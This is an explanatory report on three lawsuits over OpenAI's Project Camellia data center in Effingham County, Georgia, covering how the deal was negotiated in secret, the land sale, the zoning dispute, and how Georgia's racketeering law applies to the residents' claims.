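# The residents' lawsuit over OpenAI's Project Camellia data center in Effingham County, Georgia

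## The project, the site and the public bodies that decide

On 6 November 2026, three residents of Effingham County, Georgia, sued OpenAI, the county's development authority, county officials and others over Project Camellia, a $20 billion data center campus that OpenAI plans to build near the city of Rincon. They allege fraud and civil racketeering and want money damages (Effingham Herald, *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering*, 2026). Their lawyers describe a "concerted effort" to keep the project, the land deal and its terms secret until the land was committed (WSB-TV, *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan*, 2026).

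### What OpenAI plans to build

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data center, the servers train models like those behind ChatGPT and then run them for users. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so developers tend to give a data center's size in units of power before floor space. Project Camellia's size is given as 3.2 gigawatts.

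A gigawatt is a billion watts, and it measures how fast a place uses electricity at a given moment. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* puts a traditional "hyperscale" (very large) data center at about 100 megawatts, or a tenth of a gigawatt. At full power Camellia would draw 3.2 gigawatts, as much as 32 of those. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution equates this to the demand of 2.25 million homes, in a county of about 75,000 people. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), its announcement of 22 July, OpenAI said that the utility Georgia Power would deliver the electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032.

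That announcement gave specifics about power and the company's promises to the community, but left out the cost, acreage and floor area. OpenAI told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution at the time that it had not settled the last two. WABE's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* cites a county press release that described a $20 billion campus of four buildings on 1,400 acres. Van Brimmer's November article, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026), gives the usual figure for floor area, 4 million square feet. That is reasonably close to the figure on a state review form from July, where a county planner listed four data center buildings covering about 101 acres, or 4.4 million square feet, about 7 percent of the land.

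The plan has since gone from four buildings to six, with no increase in total floor area. Van Brimmer lists this among the changes that OpenAI presented on 17 November, but the drawing in the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026), from before the 3 November meeting, already showed six buildings.

Reports also differ on cost and jobs, mostly because they mix OpenAI's contractual commitments with its hopes. The contract is a 26-page memorandum of understanding between the county's development authority and Octans GA LLC, an OpenAI affiliate registered in Delaware. According to The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026), the company must invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five construction phases from 2028 to 2034. The total is $20 billion and 400 jobs.

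The higher investment and job figures are plans, not commitments. In *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia*, Spiess treats $20 billion as the minimum OpenAI must spend to receive its incentives, and cites Bloomberg for a planned outlay of up to $30 billion. The $30 billion figure appears in some coverage of the November suit, including the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Georgia county leaders hit with Mafia-style RICO racketeering lawsuit*. OpenAI has committed to 400 jobs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gives a projection of 400 workers at opening in 2028 and 1,000 by 2032, and OpenAI officials gave the Effingham Herald a similar range. OpenAI's announcement promised "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs", which combines temporary construction work with permanent jobs.

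### The site and its neighbors

Effingham County lies northwest of Savannah, and Rincon, with about 12,000 residents, is roughly half an hour's drive from downtown Savannah. The Camellia site is in the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, a 2,600-acre industrial park off state highway 21, about 12 miles from Savannah's port. The project would take up more than half of the park, where several logistics companies already have warehouses.

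The park dates from a 2016 deal between the development authority and OmniTRAX, a railroad and logistics company in the Broe group. According to the Effingham Herald, which obtained the document, the authority supplied the land, and OmniTRAX became the exclusive master developer for 75 years, responsible for infrastructure, marketing, sales and leases. The agreement lists warehouses, distribution, manufacturing "and/or other industrial projects" as possible uses. It does not explicitly mention data centers, but authority officials told the paper that the OpenAI project did not require amending it.

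The 1,400-acre site has changed owners. In July, The Current (2026), a news outlet that covers coastal Georgia, reported that the development authority owned it. By early September, Octans owned it, according to *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center* (Lee, 2026). One of the three lawsuits seeks to undo the land deal.

OpenAI stresses that the park already had industrial zoning, and it expects the campus to bring less traffic than warehouses there would. But The Current describes neighborhoods, apartment complexes and a shopping center near the site, and places Blandford Elementary School, which had 941 pupils in 2025, less than a mile away. A resident of the nearby town of Guyton filed a civil-rights complaint with the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which published it with the name redacted. *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*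 (2026) puts Blandford under half a mile from the site and family neighborhoods under a quarter of a mile. Neither source gives a measuring point, and on a tract this size the distance to the property line could differ a good deal from the distance to the nearest server building. The neighbors worry about noise, generator exhaust and the loss of wetlands, which depend more on where the buildings and machinery go than on where the boundary runs.

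### Who decides what

The Current reported that at an open house on 23 July, a day after the announcement, county commissioners told angry residents that the development authority had made the decisions and that commissioners had little influence over the deal. Their account is only partly correct, which matters for the lawsuits.

The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority is an appointed body that recruits employers and can hold land and offer companies lower property taxes. Its board unanimously approved the memorandum with Octans on 21 July, including a 50 percent property tax discount for 15 years. Its chief executive, Brandt Herndon, had handled the talks with OpenAI, most of them out of public view. So the commissioners were correct that the contract was the authority's.

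The county's elected Board of Commissioners writes its zoning law and votes on site plans, and a planning board reviews zoning changes. On 4 August, twelve days after the open house, the commission gave final approval to Ordinance 2026-352, which allows data centers on industrially zoned land. The residents who are suing say that the county's code requires two public hearings before a zoning change, one held by the planning board and one by the commission, and that neither took place.

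Tim Callanan, the county manager, runs the administration that carries out the commission's decisions. He has no vote on the ordinance or the site plan, but he played a large part in the project. He says he joined the discussions in January, and he worked with the development authority on the tax calculations. The residents allege that he signed a nondisclosure agreement with an OpenAI company.

Two bodies outside the county were also involved. Georgia has a review process, called Developments of Regional Impact, for very large projects whose effects are likely to cross local boundaries. The Coastal Regional Commission, a regional planning agency, carried out the review, which the state limits to 30 days. The county filed its first form on 22 July with the spaces for water use, energy supply and environmental effects left blank. Forms that Troup and Clayton counties filed the same week for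 their own data centers included estimates of water demand, traffic and tax revenue. Callanan said Effingham could fill the gaps only after it received the state's feedback, which OpenAI would then work into a formal site plan. The final report came out on 26 August, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*.

The Georgia Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, regulates Georgia Power. The Effingham Herald reported in August that the commission had approved the utility's contract with OpenAI for 3,200 megawatts (3.2 gigawatts). Earlier that month, The Current had reported that the commission could review the contract but not veto it. Either way, the commission's role was limited to electricity supply, and it had no say over whether the land could be used for a data center. OpenAI also needs a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands.

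### From zoning to construction

Effingham's industrial zoning divides uses into permitted and conditional. An owner may build a permitted use without a separate public hearing on the project if the plans meet the standards in the code. An owner may build a conditional use only after officials have reviewed that particular project in public, and they can attach conditions to it or refuse it. Lee gives warehouses and self-storage as examples of permitted uses, and a container storage yard as an example of a conditional use.

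Ordinance 2026-352 made data centers a permitted use. That settles in advance whether one should go on this land, the question neighbors most want to argue about, and leaves the county to decide only whether the layout and engineering meet its standards. Callanan said in July, before the commission's final vote on the ordinance, that he did not expect many hurdles for the site permits because the parcels were already zoned for data centers. The central issue in the zoning suit is how the county reached that vote.

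The county still has two plans to review. The site plan shows where the buildings, earth banks and planted buffers will go, and the development plan that follows gives the detailed engineering. Van Brimmer counts the site plan as the second of three reviews, which makes the regional-impact review the first.

The site plan came before the commission on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, and the commissioners put off the vote for two weeks. Richard Modliszewski, who represents Octans, told them that the plan was preliminary and that many engineering details would wait for the development plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). They approved the site plan unanimously on 17 November, according to the same paper's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). Commissioners had pressed OpenAI to go beyond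 the county's design standards, and the approved version had a longer 20-foot earth bank and a longer strip of planting to dampen sound. Crews were already preparing the site in November, and OpenAI expects to start construction in early 2027, once its development plan is approved.

At the same meeting, the commission heard a proposal to make data centers a conditional use. Its rules require it to introduce such a change at one meeting and vote at another, so it could vote no earlier than 3 December. The commissioners also postponed a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data center projects, until January. Both measures concern future projects, and the commissioners said they knew of no other upcoming ones.

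### Three lawsuits

News reports disagree on how many suits there are and whom they target. WSB-TV called the November case the second against OpenAI, counting one from September as the first. But Lee reported that the September case, which the same three residents brought through the same law firm, named only Effingham County as a defendant. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* adds that the residents did not ask the court to stop Project Camellia or its construction.

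The environmental group One Hundred Miles brought a separate case later in September, with the Southern Environmental Law Center. The group is suing the development authority, according to the Effingham Herald's *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026), and wants a judge to void key parts of the deal, as Lee (2026) reported in *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*. The plaintiffs have since asked for a ruling without a trial, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). By these accounts there are three suits, and the November case is the first to name OpenAI as a defendant.

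| | Zoning suit | Open-government suit | November suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filed** | 2 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| **Court** | Effingham County Superior Court | Effingham County Superior Court | Effingham State Court |
| **Plaintiffs** | Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr., Raymond Carver | One Hundred Miles, with the Southern Environmental Law Center | Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr., Raymond Carver |
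| **Defendants** | Effingham County | The development authority | OpenAI, the development authority, county officials and others |
| **Main allegation** | The county changed its zoning law without the required public hearings | The authority broke open-meetings and public-records law | Fraud and a racketeering conspiracy |
| **What the plaintiffs ask** | Void Ordinance 2026-352 and bar its use unless the county follows the required procedures | Void key parts of the deal, including the land deal | Money damages |

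## How the deal was made before the public knew

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI came to Effingham County comes from two newspaper investigations. The Current GA filed 12 requests under Georgia's open-records law, reviewed more than 150 pages of agreements, meeting minutes and tax data, and relied on unnamed people close to the talks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also reviewed public records and spoke for an hour with the two officials who probably knew the most, county manager Tim Callanan and development authority chief executive Brandt Herndon.

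The Current GA and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution both report that Georgia Power introduced OpenAI to the authority in the fall of 2025, that nondisclosure agreements kept the talks private, and that residents learned of the project on 22 July 2026, the day after the authority approved it. The Current GA gives Georgia Power a much larger role, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution explains in more detail why the site's zoning already suited a data center. Neither reported what OpenAI paid for the land, which became public only in November.

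### Public land under private control

The development authority chose the land near Rincon in 2004. It condemned the property, using a public body's power to take private land for a public purpose, and then bought it from International Paper in 2006 for about $31 million. This history comes from the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. The article also reports that the vote on the 2016 deal with OmniTRAX and Broe was 7 to 1 and that no current board member took part.

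That deal gave the companies a 75-year role as master developer and made them the authority's "attorney-in-fact", so they can sign contracts and applications in its name. The county reviews the site plan for each project but has no say over whom the developer recruits or on what terms. Herndon, who later became chief executive, told the Effingham Herald there was "some good and bad in the agreement, but the agreement is the agreement." He said the authority had lacked the staff and money to develop 2,600 acres itself.

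A public body owned the land, but a company seeking a site there could negotiate for it with a private firm. This arrangement seems to have confused even officials. *2 Effingham voters quiz their commissioner* (The Current GA, 2026) reports that Roger Burdette, a county commissioner, told residents that the sale was a deal between private owners over which elected officials had no oversight. He was wrong about the owner, and when a resident pressed him, he conceded that commissioners nominate the authority's board.

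### Georgia Power makes the introduction

Georgia Power wanted data centers as customers because they would raise its earnings, and it had been informing counties about the industry since at least February 2025. At the Effingham commissioners' retreat in Atlanta that month, the utility presented its plans to generate more electricity for data centers across the state. The only local detail in the presentation, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was a new gas turbine at Plant McIntosh, a power station near Rincon.

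In October 2025, the commissioners held another retreat, at a beach resort on St. Simons Island, where they heard a second presentation that was much closer to a sales pitch. A Georgia Power executive described what a data center could do for Effingham's economy, using hypothetical revenue figures. Only The Current GA reports this presentation, which matters because it gave elected commissioners a pitch tailored to their county shortly before OpenAI appeared.

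On 30 October, Georgia Power brokered the first meeting between OpenAI and the development authority. Both investigations credit the utility with the introduction, but Herndon doesn't mention it in The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026), where he says that OpenAI first contacted him "last fall". An unnamed source told The Current GA that Georgia Power was meeting all the "hyperscalers", the few companies that build the largest data centers. OpenAI was comparing sites around the country at the time. Aaron McLear, its vice president for communications, said it chose Effingham for the utility infrastructure and the zoning already in place, according to The Current GA's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026).

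The talks sped up in the new year. Herndon spoke to OpenAI by video several times a week, and officials deliberately put few details in writing. OpenAI was also negotiating with Georgia Power over electricity and with Broe over the land, and the project needed all three deals. County officials took no part in those other talks, The Current GA's sources said, though Herndon kept asking for assurances that they were on track.

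More local officials learned of the plan. Callanan joined in January. The school superintendent, Yancy Ford, heard about it in February and was skeptical at first. Some of the elected commissioners knew by the spring. In March the agreement covering the 1,400 acres "moved forward", which may or may not mean that anyone signed it then.

### Who signed nondisclosure agreements

OpenAI insisted on nondisclosure agreements while it compared sites, because it would have less bargaining power if the competing communities could talk openly. Herndon confirmed that the development authority signed one. He told the Effingham Herald that the agreement barred officials from discussing the project publicly before the announcement, and that about 75 percent of the companies the authority works with require one.

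The evidence about Callanan is weaker. In the zoning suit, the three residents allege that he signed an agreement with OpenAI OpCo LLC that kept him from telling the public about the project. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution writes that OpenAI wanted "Effingham officials" to sign, which would fit the allegation, but it does not name him. The Current GA names only Herndon as bound by an agreement. A signed copy would settle the point, but neither investigation quotes any of the agreements.

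These contracts appear to have covered only OpenAI's project. Officials could still discuss data centers in general, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution points out. Commissioners in neighboring Bulloch County did so in the spring, passing a 90-day moratorium to give themselves time to write rules, although their chairman said they knew of no proposals. Callanan says Effingham didn't need such a discussion because its industrial zoning was already strict enough.

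Burdette, Ford and other commissioners who knew of the talks had not signed any agreement, according to The Current GA. Burdette kept quiet by choice, because he said he did not want to scare OpenAI away.

OpenAI released Herndon from his agreement on 13 July, eight days before the authority voted, according to public records found by The Current GA. If the release was complete, Herndon could have told residents about the project in the week before the vote. Instead, on 20 July, county officials told the Effingham Herald that a deal was ready and demanded that the paper hold the news until the day after the meeting.

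### What residents heard in the spring

By April 2026, Georgia lawmakers had introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate or pause data centers, all of which stalled, and people in Effingham had begun to hear rumors. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Weighs Data Center Interest in Southeast Georgia* (2026) reported the county's public position. Leaders said there were "no concrete proposals or confirmed projects" from data center companies. Herndon acknowledged "several" inquiries but said the county was not actively recruiting data centers, and that the authority was doing its research "in case something were to come this direction". He also said officials would emphasize public transparency when evaluating any proposal.

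Some of this was defensible, if read narrowly. Callanan said in late July that OpenAI had made its formal offer about a month earlier, so in April the county may well have had no written proposal, and Georgia Power had done the recruiting. But by April Herndon had been negotiating with OpenAI for months, and the land agreement had moved forward. A resident who read that article would have wrongly believed that no deal was close. Whether the statements amount to fraud depends on more than whether they misled people.

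The Current GA, citing the Effingham Herald, reports a stronger denial. It says Herndon told a town hall in Rincon on 21 April that the authority was not actively *considering* a data center. The Herald article uses the word "recruiting", and the only town hall it mentions was in Savannah. The Current's investigation also first placed Callanan at the 21 April event and later corrected that. Using these remarks as evidence of deceit will require a recording or a witness, because the two verbs differ substantially in meaning.

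Kristen Stampfer, a Bulloch County resident who founded the nonprofit Coastal Communities United, tried to check the rumors by requesting county communications. She told the Effingham Herald that the request had turned up nothing relevant and that the development authority had issued denials. The officials' habit of keeping details off paper could explain the empty result, as could the wording of the request or the fact that Herndon's authority, not the county, was running the talks.

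### The trip to Texas

In late April or May, Effingham commissioners, the school superintendent and members of the development authority flew to Abilene, Texas, to see an OpenAI data center. Callanan also went, and said the overnight trip took up one working day. They saw running data centers with closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, and walked through an inactive building. They also talked to local leaders, who praised the company. Burdette said the visit turned him from a skeptic into a supporter, and he told residents the place was "quieter than a machine shop".

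It is still unclear who paid for the trip. Burdette told residents at the open house that OpenAI had paid for his visit while it was negotiating with the county, and The Current GA reported at the time that the company had paid for the delegation. Two weeks later, the outlet's investigation cited an unnamed person who said officials had bought their own airfare and the authority had covered the hotels. The outlet had asked for the expense records but had not received them when it published. Burdette went on the trip and had little reason to invent a detail that embarrassed him, though he may not have known who paid.

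On 6 May, representatives of OpenAI and Georgia Power, including site engineers, met Governor Brian Kemp in his Atlanta office. The meeting was closed to the public and apparently to the county; the list of attendees included no Effingham officials. The governor's briefing memo did not mention building a data center, according to The Current GA. When reporters asked, the governor's office and the company would not discuss what they called a "private meeting".

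### The vote on 21 July

OpenAI had told the county that it expected to be ready to sign in July or October. The two sides settled on Tuesday, 21 July, two days before the development authority would normally have met. Two people familiar with the planning told The Current GA that OpenAI chose the date. On 15 July, Georgia Power and OpenAI sent the Georgia Public Service Commission a draft electricity contract of about 100 pages, the terms of which are not public.

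The authority announced the new date three business days ahead, in an email to seven people, including Herndon himself, Callanan, the past and current heads of the Chamber of Commerce, and the editor of the Effingham Herald, the weekly that runs the county's legal notices. The Herald had come out on 15 July and would not publish again until the day after the vote. The authority posted a notice on its building but not on its website or Facebook page. The agenda listed a vote on "Project Gateway", a codename that would have meant little to anyone outside the talks.

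The meeting was open to the public, but no one from the public came except three people from OpenAI. The board unanimously approved the memorandum of understanding. Herndon said afterward that all the authority's meetings are open, as state law requires, and that few people ever attend them. The open-government suit will test whether the notice given for the meeting was adequate.

The memorandum left out one of OpenAI's main promises. According to The Current GA's source, the company had offered $20 million in community grants and raised the offer to $80 million in the last days of the talks. The contract does not mention the larger sum, although McLear said the money would come.

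The residents' zoning suit also alleges that officials did not properly announce an executive session, the part of a meeting that a public body may close, according to the Effingham Herald. The records described in the press so far show private negotiations followed by a poorly advertised public vote, but neither investigation reports on such a session.

### The announcement and the open house

OpenAI and the county announced Project Camellia the next day. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority issued the local press release, *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026), jointly with the Board of Commissioners and the school district. The board thus shared credit for the deal, though a day later commissioners denied having influence over it.

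Residents had just over 24 hours' notice of the open house on the evening of 23 July at the Effingham College and Career Academy in Rincon. Turnout was still very large for a small town, though estimates varied. The Effingham Herald's *Hundreds Pack OpenAI Data Center Meeting in Effingham* reported more than 500 people inside and hundreds more protesting outside. The Current GA put the total at nearly 1,000, with about 300 outside. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hot topic, cool reception* (2026) reported several hundred inside and more than 100 protesters.

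Visitors passed through metal detectors into a hall of information tables, where dozens of OpenAI staff answered questions about water, power, noise and jobs. There was no general question session, and many people left unsatisfied. The head of the development authority referred The Current GA's reporters to OpenAI when they asked about water, and commissioners referred angry residents back to the authority. William McDonald, who lives in Guyton, told the Effingham Herald that officials could not answer people's questions. He had heard that the talks had gone on for at least six months, but according to the records they had lasted almost nine.

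Some people minded the secrecy more than the data center itself. Chris Barber, who lives within a few miles of the site and works in artificial intelligence, said he saw the technology's benefits but objected to the location and to how officials had handled the project. His wife had learned of it from a school district email. Others welcomed the plan. Nicholas Dowling, an AI consultant from Rincon, had already sent OpenAI his résumé, and he praised the company for engaging the community "this early".

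McLear told The Current GA that night, "It's a done deal." But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief policy officer, told the Effingham Herald that the company had to "earn the right to build this". McLear was closer to the truth on the main decisions. The authority had approved the contract and OpenAI had secured the land, so the decisions residents could still change were mostly about the site's layout and engineering. An online petition against the project had more than 7,000 signatures by that evening and more than 10,000 two days later.

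### What OpenAI paid for the land

Octans bought the site in July. The state review form that the county filed on 22 July still listed the development authority as the owner, so the sale may have closed after the announcement, but the form could have been out of date.

In August, Herndon told his board that the authority's funds had grown by $350 million after the sale, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Land Sale Could Bring $38.6M in Effingham Tax Relief*. The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026) calculated that this was enough to fund the county government for four years. Many people took the $350 million for the sale price.

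Octans paid $773.6 million for about 1,440 acres, according to financial records described in the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). The public authority that owned the land received about $346.5 million, or 45 percent of the price. Another $406 million, about 52 percent, went to Savannah Industrial Development LLC or to others on its behalf. In August 2025, a lawyer writing for OmniTRAX identified that company as an OmniTRAX affiliate and the park's master developer (Joe, 2025).

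Herndon's figure accurately stated what the authority received, but it gave residents a poor idea of the transaction. OpenAI paid about $537,000 an acre. The authority paid roughly $12,000 an acre in 2006, if its $31 million bought all of today's park. Some of the increase reflects two decades of inflation and development, but much of it probably reflects how badly OpenAI wanted a large industrial site near high-voltage power lines. The increase also shows how much the private developer stood to gain while the talks stayed confidential.

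The Current GA reported in August that the authority would have to take back legal title to the site, though not control of it, for OpenAI to get its property tax discount. It was unclear when the transfer would happen or whether it would involve any payment.

### Which came first, the zoning or the deal

The residents say that Ordinance 2026-352 "paved the way" for Project Camellia while officials were working on the project in private. The ordinance came after the deal, but the county had listed data centers as a permitted industrial use well before OpenAI first met with the authority.

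| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 or January 2025 | The commission adopts a table of permitted uses that includes data centers | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (late 2024); Effingham Herald (January 2025, for light industrial land) |
| April 2025 | The commission extends the table to heavy industrial land | Effingham Herald |
| 30 October 2025 | OpenAI first meets the development authority | The Current GA |
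| 21 July 2026 | The authority approves the memorandum; the commission discusses changes to permitted uses | The Current GA, in its investigation and its report on the announcement |
| 4 August 2026 | The commission gives final approval to Ordinance 2026-352 | Effingham Herald |

The two dates for the first version of the table are weeks apart and may refer to different steps in adopting it. The April extension matters more because the OpenAI site has both light and heavy industrial zoning, but the county made that change six months before OpenAI's first known contact. Callanan said the county had taken a fairly standard list of uses and that nobody had asked it to include data centers. The table was ten pages long, and the data center entry drew little attention.

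This makes it unlikely that the county wrote the 2025 table for OpenAI. The county may still have considered data centers, since Georgia Power first presented to commissioners two months before the April extension, but no reporting links the presentation to the extension.

The effect of Ordinance 2026-352 is less clear. The Effingham Herald's report on the zoning suit says the ordinance allowed data centers on industrial land, which seems to conflict with the paper's earlier report that the commission had allowed them in 2025. The Current GA corrected its report on the announcement in July to say that the changes commissioners discussed on 21 July did not include data centers, which were already on the list. If those changes became Ordinance 2026-352, as the timing suggests, the ordinance may have revised the table without altering the entry for data centers. Lee (2026) describes the suit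 as a challenge to the listing itself, with the residents arguing that the county should have held a public hearing before it allowed data centers without conditions.

If the 2025 table was valid and Ordinance 2026-352 left it unchanged, data centers would probably remain a permitted use even if the residents persuaded a judge to strike down the ordinance. If the ordinance first made data centers lawful on this land, the authority approved a $20 billion data center two weeks before the zoning allowed one.

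## The November lawsuit: what the residents allege and what they must prove

The November suit could succeed even if the zoning was valid. Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr. and Raymond Carver allege that OpenAI and local officials deceived the people of Effingham County, and deception can cause a loss whether or not the county's table of permitted uses was in order. The claim avoids the weakest point of the three residents' zoning suit, but to win on racketeering they must show that people committed crimes, not just that the county skipped a required step, as in the zoning suit.

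### The residents' case

The Savannah law firm Savage, Turner, Pinckney, Savage, Sprouse & Gilluly, which also brought the zoning suit, filed the case in Effingham State Court, according to WSB-TV. Georgia's state courts can award money, but the power to issue an injunction halting a project belongs to the superior courts, so the choice of court fits the request for damages. Greg Gilluly, one of the firm's lawyers, is a former federal prosecutor, Lee reported in September, and that experience should help in a civil case based on criminal statutes.

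Tom's Hardware lists the defendants as the county commissioners, other county leaders, and OpenAI and its affiliates. WSB-TV adds the development authority and "other associated parties". Two OpenAI affiliates have appeared in the dispute so far. Octans GA LLC signed the memorandum and bought the land, and the county manager allegedly signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI OpCo LLC.

The Effingham Herald reported two claims, fraud and civil racketeering, both concerning the alleged effort to keep the deal secret. The residents say the project has reduced the value of their property, and they point to purchase offers for nearby homes. Such offers can be good evidence because they show what buyers would pay, but a jury would need to compare offers on similar houses from before and after the announcement on 22 July.

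Their lawyers say the suit is an "attack on the ways" the defendants acted, not on artificial intelligence. Gilluly had made a similar point about the zoning suit in September, telling Lee that "the people deserve transparency in their government actions". The distinction is also useful in court, because building a data center is lawful and racketeering law concerns the methods people use to get what they want.

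Much of the public record helps the residents, especially the habit of keeping details off paper, the reassurances county leaders gave in April, and the silence that continued after OpenAI released Brandt Herndon, the authority's chief executive, from his nondisclosure agreement.

A statement from Jamie DeLoach, a county commissioner, also helps the residents. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, reports that DeLoach said the commissioners had asked tough questions about environmental impact and other issues. The statement, which DeLoach meant as reassurance, means that commissioners had examined the project before their constituents knew it existed. It is also hard to reconcile with the commissioners' claim the next evening that they had had little influence.

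A jury could also see the $773.6 million land sale as a motive for the secrecy, but the sale alone does not prove wrongdoing, because lawful deals can be just as profitable.

The nearby Blandford Elementary School matters more to the residents' story than to their legal claims. Parents had an obvious reason to want a say, which makes the silence look worse. But no racketeering law forbids putting a lawful building near a school, and any claim for harm to pupils would belong to the pupils. The school affects these plaintiffs' damages only if having it so close to the campus has made their homes harder to sell.

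### How Georgia's racketeering law works

RICO stands for Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations. Congress passed the original law in 1970, mainly to help prosecute the leaders of organized crime, and Georgia adopted its own version in 1980. Both laws allow private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, and both are now used far beyond organized crime.

*Ga. Code § 16-14-4* forbids acquiring property, including land, through a pattern of racketeering activity. It also forbids anyone who works for or with an "enterprise" from taking part in the enterprise through such a pattern, and it forbids conspiring or trying to do either.

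Each of these fits part of the allegations. The first could cover Octans' purchase of the site. The second could cover officials, because Georgia's definition of an enterprise includes governmental bodies. The residents can therefore treat the development authority itself as the enterprise. The conspiracy rule could cover people who agreed to the plan but left the criminal acts to others.

A later section of the act, reproduced by FindLaw, lets private people sue even if prosecutors have brought no charges. Anyone injured "by reason of" a violation can claim three times their actual damages, plus attorney's fees and the reasonable costs of investigating and suing. The court can add punitive damages "where appropriate", and either side can demand a jury.

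The residents must therefore prove that someone committed crimes on the act's list, that those crimes formed a pattern, that the defendants used the pattern in one of the ways the act forbids, and that the residents lost money because of it.

### Finding a crime on the list

"Racketeering activity" is the act's term for the crimes it covers, and lawyers call each one a predicate act. Justia's *2024 Code of Georgia* (2024) lists 43 categories of state crime, from homicide and arson to payday lending, and the act also covers the crimes on the federal RICO list.

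The list of predicate acts does not include several things the residents complain about, such as breaking the open-meetings law, changing the zoning without a hearing, and signing a nondisclosure agreement. It also does not include ordinary civil fraud. A jury could agree that officials behaved badly in all these ways but would still have to reject the racketeering claim unless the same conduct also amounted to a listed crime.

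The state crime that fits best is making false statements. The law applies to someone who knowingly lies, or who hides an important fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", in a matter within the jurisdiction of a state or local government. The ban on hiding facts appeals to the residents because they are complaining more about concealment than about lies.

But the law protects government agencies from deceit, and in this case it was residents who were uninformed. In *Haley v. State* (2011), the Georgia Supreme Court held that a speaker must expect the false statement to reach an agency with the authority to act on it. Remarks to a newspaper or a town hall, such as those Herndon made in April, don't easily meet that test, while forms filed with an agency are more likely to. The county's July review form to the state was incomplete, but leaving a space blank is hardly making a false statement.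 A false statement to the commission would also count, though several commissioners already knew about the project.

The federal list includes wire fraud, which means using phone calls, email or other electronic communication across state lines to carry out a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit. The residents could point to Herndon's regular video calls with OpenAI as the communications, but they would have difficulty showing a scheme to obtain their property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), which arose from a state-funded development project in Buffalo, New York, the US Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need for an economic decision is not enough for wire fraud. The scheme has to aim at the victim's money or property in a more traditional sense. The neighbors of Project Camellia lost information and, they say, home value, but no defendant obtained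 that value.

Theft by deception is hard to argue because OpenAI did not take the land from the residents. The authority owned it and sold it willingly. The residents could make the bolder argument that the public was cheated, since it received only 45 percent of the price of public land, but that split may just follow from the authority's 2016 contract with its developer. Even if something was wrong with the split, the loss would fall on the authority, which is a defendant, and on taxpayers generally, rather than on three homeowners in particular.

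Bribery is also on the list, but the reporting on Project Camellia describes no bribe. Sources disagree over who paid for the officials' trip to see OpenAI's data center in Texas. Paying for a site visit is bribery only if the company meant to buy an official act, and Georgia's bribery statute exempts reasonable travel costs for some kinds of meetings.

The racketeering claim is probably weakest here. To fix this, the residents would need either a specific false statement that a specific person made to an agency that could act on it, or evidence of a scheme to obtain someone's property. Georgia's rules also require fraud allegations to be specific, so a general account of secrecy is not enough. The conflicting reports of Herndon's April remarks would not meet that standard without a recording or a witness.

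### Pattern and standard of proof

If the residents can prove the crimes, proving a pattern should be much easier. Georgia requires at least two acts of racketeering activity that share something, such as a purpose, victims or participants, and the last act must come within four years of an earlier one. The acts can all be part of a single scheme. The talks over Project Camellia took less than nine months, well within the four-year limit.

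A federal RICO case would be harder. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prosecutors still need RICO despite criticism in Young Thug and Diddy trials* (2025), the lawyer Chris Timmons explains that federal law requires proof of continuity, meaning that the crimes went on for a substantial time or threatened to. Georgia's law can reach brief schemes. Fulton County Superior Court's *Order on Defendants' Challenges to Count One* (2024) rejected challenges from John Eastman and Shawn Still, two defendants in the state's prosecution over the 2020 presidential election, who argued that the racketeering count against them should fail for lack of continuity, among other reasons. A trial court's ruling does not bind the judge in Effingham, but the statute's wording supports the same conclusion.

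The standard of proof also favors the residents. Private plaintiffs have to prove the predicate acts only by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the acts more likely than not happened, while criminal prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Georgia Supreme Court unanimously ruled this way in 2005 in *Williams General Corporation v. Stone et al* (FindLaw), a trade secrets dispute between a company and the people behind Stone Cold Concerts. It reversed the Court of Appeals, which had required "clear and convincing" evidence, a middle standard, on the theory that triple damages are a form of punishment.

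They treated triple damages as compensation and as a reward for people who enforce the law when public prosecutors lack the resources. Only the act's punitive damages are meant to punish, and Georgia law generally requires clear and convincing evidence for those. A jury that found the residents' account only slightly more convincing than the defendants' could therefore award triple damages but not punitive damages.

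### Whether the secrecy caused the loss

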